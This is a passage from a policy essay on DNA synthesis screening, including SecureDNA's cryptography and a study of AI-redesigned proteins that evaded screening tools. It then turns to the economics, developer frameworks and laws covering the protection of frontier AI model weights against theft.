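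The customer check is necessary because staff can rarely infer a motive from a sequence alone. A vaccine laboratory has good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus. False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Its staff must investigate about 1,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. If they get used to approving flagged orders, even accurate software will do little to stop it.

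Screening DNA orders requires protecting both the orders and the list of hazards they are checked against. An order may contain an unpublished drug design that the customer doesn't want to share with an outside screening service. The list is sensitive because anyone who reads it would learn which sequences specialists consider dangerous. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit foundation, offers a screening system that keeps both confidential. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe its cryptography in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

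In simplified form, the system works like this:

1. The company's computer divides the order into short pieces and turns each piece into a number, h.
2. It chooses a random secret number, r, and sends out h^r, which disguises h.
3. Several independent servers each hold part of a secret key, k. They apply their parts and return the results, which the company combines into h^(rk).
4. The company removes r, which leaves h^k, and sends this to a database that holds every hazard in the same disguised form. A match means the order needs attention.

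After each step, the computers divide by a fixed large number and keep only the remainder. A small example with 23 as the fixed number shows how this gives the right answer. Let h be 2, r be 5, and the numbers held by two servers be 3 and 4, which makes k equal to 7. The company computes 2^5, or 32, and sends the remainder, 9. One server returns 16 (the remainder of 9^3) and the other returns 6 (the remainder of 9^4). Their product is 96, which leaves a remainder of 4. To undo its secret 5, the company raises 4 to the ninth power and gets a remainder of 13. This is also the remainder of 2^7, but the company never learned that the key was 7, and the servers never received the 2.

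The numbers used in practice are so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards. The key servers receive only disguised pieces of an order, and a thief who copied the hazard database could not read it without the key, which no single server holds. The cryptography protects secrets but doesn't make the hazard list more complete, and a company still has to check its customers. No screening system can detect whether an intruder altered an honest customer's design before it arrived.

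### A gap that AI exposed

Comparing a DNA order with known hazards works best when new hazards resemble old ones. AI tools can propose proteins that may do the same job as natural ones despite having considerably different sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a *Science* paper led by researchers at Microsoft, tested whether screening software would detect such proteins.

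Researchers used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools. The tools worked well on natural proteins but did not reliably detect the redesigned ones. Before publishing, the team shared the problem confidentially with the companies and organisations responsible for screening and helped develop improvements. On average, the updated tools detected about 97 per cent of the variants the team judged most likely to still work.

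The team used computers to predict which proteins would function but made none of them, so many of the remaining 3 per cent may not work. The study is still good evidence that the gap was real, because the tools missed sequences that their own developers wanted to catch. It also shows that screening companies can improve their defences in months if researchers warn them privately before publishing, much as software makers patch a flaw before its details come out. But the next generation of design tools may require another update.

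Publishing everything would have helped people who wanted to test or defeat the screening, so the team placed its sensitive data and some of its code under tiered access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, reviews access requests. *Science* accepted this arrangement, which lets qualified researchers check the work. Scientists in the mousepox and H5N1 disputes had largely faced a choice between publishing the details and suppressing them.

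### Screening law in the US, EU and UK

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private groups in the United States began this kind of screening after scientists built a poliovirus in 2002, and companies had software for voluntary screening by the middle of that decade. Responsible companies later agreed on a common procedure, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer.

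In the US, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* made screening DNA orders a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace it. One part of the old framework, due to begin on 13 October 2026, would have required companies to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

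The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- **Buyers.** Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- **Suppliers.** They must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more letters, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
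- **Software.** NIST, the federal standards agency, will set standards, maintain the list of hazards and test screening systems by trying to defeat them.
- **Benchtop machines.** A new machine must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind privately funded laboratories or companies that serve only private customers, and a later president can change it.

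Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped the policy would lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines. She regards screening as one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

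Only Congress can extend the duty to every US supplier. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* adds that the bill would create a place at NIST to test new biosecurity tools. The House has a similar bill, but neither had become law by mid-November. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next session, which begins in January 2027.

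In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with leaders of American DNA companies, calling for compulsory screening of DNA orders. The letter is described in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise it. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want a law, since it would impose the same costs on competitors who don't screen. The case for a law still holds, because those competitors are the weak point of the voluntary system.

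The European Commission included screening in its proposal for a Biotech Act, published in December 2025. The proposal will not be binding unless the European Parliament and member governments adopt it, though the American advocacy group ARI (2026) describes it as a bill that has to pass. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that New Zealand has its own initiative. She thinks US rules may spread screening abroad through economic incentives instead of diplomacy, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to meet American standards.

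### How biology differs from AI

Most biological data is already public, and the rest is spread across universities, companies and public agencies. No one can protect it the way a leading AI company can protect its most valuable model, by guarding a few copies of one enormous file. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes American biological data as so fragmented that researchers struggle to combine it. A shared platform could help both scientists who want to train models and security officers who want to protect the data.

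If 30 laboratories each store sensitive data and each has a 2 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 45 per cent. Moving the data to one shared platform with the same 2 per cent risk would make a breach much less likely, but an intruder could then reach all 30 datasets. The platform would therefore need much better protection than a typical laboratory has. Universities can rarely spend as much on security as AI companies do, and the secure environments that Bloomfield and colleagues want would also need enough computing power to train AI models.

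Most of the data in the highest levels comes from the United States, according to the summary of a podcast discussion by Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. American rules could therefore cover much of it, perhaps beginning with conditions on NIH grants. But a database in one country can publish data that another country restricts, so Bloomfield and colleagues think the system can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

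Biology's main security advantage over AI is that using stolen information requires a physical step. Somebody who steals a genome usually needs a supplier to make the DNA, and the supplier can refuse the order even when every earlier control has failed. Synthesis screening is more urgent than restricting most data because, unlike new access rules, it can stop the use of information that has been public for years.

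## Who sets the required level and who pays

DNA companies that want to sell to federally funded American laboratories will soon have to meet a screening standard set by others. AI developers still largely decide for themselves how well to protect their model weights, and they pay for that protection. A developer has good reason to consider how a theft would hurt the company, but much of the damage could be to people who have no say in how much it spends on security.

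### Losses that fall on outsiders

An externality, in economics, is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Moore and Anderson (2011) argue that information systems tend to fail when the person who protects a system is not the one who suffers if it fails. For example, hospital directors and insurers buy medical records systems, and their interest in controlling costs can conflict with patients' interest in privacy. Banks encourage online banking because it saves them money on branches, but customers bear part of the resulting fraud losses.

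AI developers have their own reasons to prevent theft. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that losing one could endanger the developer's business. But the developer would still have its own copy, and it would lose few customers to an intelligence agency that used the stolen one in secret. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, patients would suffer most of the harm.

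In the earlier illustration of Gordon and Loeb's model, a leak costs the company $100 million and the world $10 billion. The company would spend about $12 million on security, while society would want it to spend about $214 million. The extra $202 million would reduce the world's expected loss by about $2 billion but the company's by only about $20 million, so a company that considered only its own finances would refuse to spend it.

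Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues later extended the model to include losses to outsiders, in a paper included in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). They showed that these losses raise the best level of spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected harm to outsiders. The best level of protection for society can therefore be much higher than the company would choose, but it is still limited.

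*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to firms that use AI. If outsiders bear part of the loss from a breach, a firm may deploy more capable AI than is best for society. Competition can make this worse by pushing firms to adopt the most capable system even when, without rivals, they would gain more from a weaker one. If policymakers can't improve a firm's defences, they have to rely more on limiting what it deploys.

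### What developers have promised

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, including the theft of model weights. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, promising to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. The original policy also committed the company to pause if it could not introduce them in time.

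Anthropic calls its current safeguards ASL-3. The security measures in its plans for this level include approval by several people before anyone can access the model weights, decoy copies to expose intruders, and searches of its offices for hidden listening devices (Anthropic, 2026).

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had recruited or compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a prompt that defeated its safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. Having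 few potential thieves makes theft less likely, but any one of them could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model at once.

The February 2026 rewrite went further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause and moved SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version dated July, separates what every developer should do from what the company will do regardless of its rivals:

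| What a model can do | Security recommended for all developers | What Anthropic plans on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Roughly SL4 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; propose ways to detect the threat early |
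| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large AI research teams | Roughly SL4, plus controls that bind even the chief executive | Fund ambitious security research; log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats |

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It says that if it stopped to build better defences while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay its own work if it has a clear lead with an extremely capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have made such arguments and its own protection is weaker than theirs.

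Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but later viewed it more favourably. The old policy had a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival did not match them, so the promise to pause was weaker than many people believed. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive measures. Existing protections stayed in place, and the company now publishes regular risk reports and a list of security goals. But Anthropic still sets those goals and largely judges its own progress. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

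Rivals' frameworks have similar conditions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls for models with dangerous abilities but lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended specific RAND security levels, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research, and warned that these measures would be worth much less if other developers did not adopt them.

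*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study was done for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

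The ratings cover risk management as a whole and measure what companies put in writing, so a developer with excellent security and a vague framework would score badly. The ratings also predate Anthropic's rewrite. Still, they support the complaint that outsiders cannot hold companies to these documents, because many companies write only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

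### What the law requires

Legislators have started to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties.

| Law | What it requires on security | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Adequate protection for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings that house them; companies that sign the code must state which attackers they aim to stop | The EU's AI Office | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
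| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights, and then follow it | The state attorney general, who can seek fines | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | January 2027 |

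None of these laws requires a particular RAND level. The European code comes closest to a common minimum, since signatories must defend against insiders and against outside attackers who do not work for a state. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

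California's law mostly requires companies to keep promises they wrote themselves. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The maximum fine is also far smaller than the $202 million gap in the example, so a fine alone would not persuade that company to close it.

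The rules also differ on when a developer must report a theft. Signatories of the European code must report the theft of weights to the AI Office within five days. Under SB 53, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer might therefore have to report it under the European code but not under SB 53.

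Courts could make the developer of a stolen model pay for outsiders' losses in addition to bearing its own. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns, and victims would have to show that the attacker used the model stolen from that company.

### Help from the state

A company cannot buy everything it needs to resist a foreign intelligence service. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). For example, a security team that knew which suppliers a foreign agency had targeted could inspect those suppliers' parts first.

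By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect unauthorised distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A draft bill and a report by the House China committee both proposed a government-supported centre for this work. In November a House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report on Chinese AI models also recommended sharing threat information. Sharing suits distillation because the suspicious requests appear in several companies' records. However, a company that discovers a theft of its weights has commercial reasons not to disclose the theft.

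On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for details of their defences (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). Khanna wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

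As a member of the minority party, Khanna could ask for the data but could not compel the companies to provide it. Full answers would help fill the gap in the public record of attempted thefts, though only for detected attempts. A regular, confidential report to a government agency would be more useful than a single set of letters because it would show whether attacks were becoming more frequent.

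Governments can provide secure buildings and vet staff more thoroughly than private employers can. But the US government generally grants security clearances only to citizens, so requiring clearances would exclude many researchers at American AI companies. A separate check for people who handle model weights would affect fewer of them than requiring clearances for the whole company.

There is a good case for spending public money on a company's information security, because in the example 99 per cent of the harm from a leak falls on people outside the company. But taxpayers would also be protecting the company's trade secrets, so a government could reasonably charge for the service or demand inspections in return.

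### The price of acting alone

No reliable public figure exists for the cost of SL4 or SL5. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says only that closing the gaps would take substantial investment. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, described even ASL-3 as a great deal of work and considered SL5 impossible at present.

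Delay may cost more than equipment. Rosen says the isolation, supplier checks and access limits needed to defend against a major state could slow research. Suppose a company has sales of $2 billion a month and these measures delay its next model by one month. If the delay costs it a tenth of that month's sales, it loses $200 million, which is nearly as much as the total security budget that would be best for society in the example.

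Competition also reduces what one careful company can achieve. If five developers had equally capable models, and a state had a 50 per cent chance of stealing each one in a given year, the state would have a 97 per cent chance of obtaining at least one. If a single developer cut its own risk to 5 per cent, the state's chance would fall only to 94 per cent. If all five did so, it would fall to 23 per cent. A developer that acts alone pays the full price of its added security for very little public benefit, so a common rule could achieve more than separate promises.

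This reasoning does not excuse a developer with a clear lead, because a thief cannot find an equivalent model elsewhere. It is also a stronger argument for regulation than for waiting. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic, by its own logic, should campaign harder for binding rules. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, also thinks developers should be required to do more.

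### Objections to binding rules

Fixed rules can become outdated. A regulator might have approved a limit on outgoing data that looked safe until researchers showed how far a thief could compress a model's weights. Anthropic now calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and RAND said in 2024 that companies should treat its levels as guidelines, not as requirements or part of a compliance regime.

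A law can avoid much of this problem by naming the attackers a company must stop and letting its engineers choose the methods. It is then hard to check whether those methods work. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good protection, and a company that writes its own security case has an interest in approving it. Independent teams could try to steal a harmless file stored under the same protection as the weights. Such tests can expose weak security, but no hired team can fully imitate a major state. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has backed letting outside evaluators into companies' internal systems to examine their models and safeguards, according to ProtoThema.

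Strict security requirements may also protect large companies from competition. A security bill of $214 million is about 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but more than twice the annual revenue of a company with $100 million. California therefore applies its framework requirement only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. The exemption is sensible for most small companies, because their models are weaker than ones anybody can download, but it would be a mistake for a small company with an exceptionally dangerous model, which is worth as much to a thief as the same model at a large company. A threshold based on what the model can do would fit the risk better, and small developers could rent space in a shared secure facility instead of building their own.

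The objection to state involvement is harder to answer, because a government that owns the building and vets the staff can decide who works on a model and may be able to take the weights. Officials can also pressure companies without owning anything, as the NSA reportedly did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research.

Some kinds of help require less government control than others. An agency can warn a company about an attack, or test its defences, without holding a copy of the model. Legislators could require a court order before any agency obtained the weights, and give an independent inspector access to the record of who had used them. These limits would be easiest to keep at SL3, which a company can reach mostly by itself. At SL5, where RAND expects developers to need help from national security agencies, the public would have to rely on the government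 to obey its own rules.
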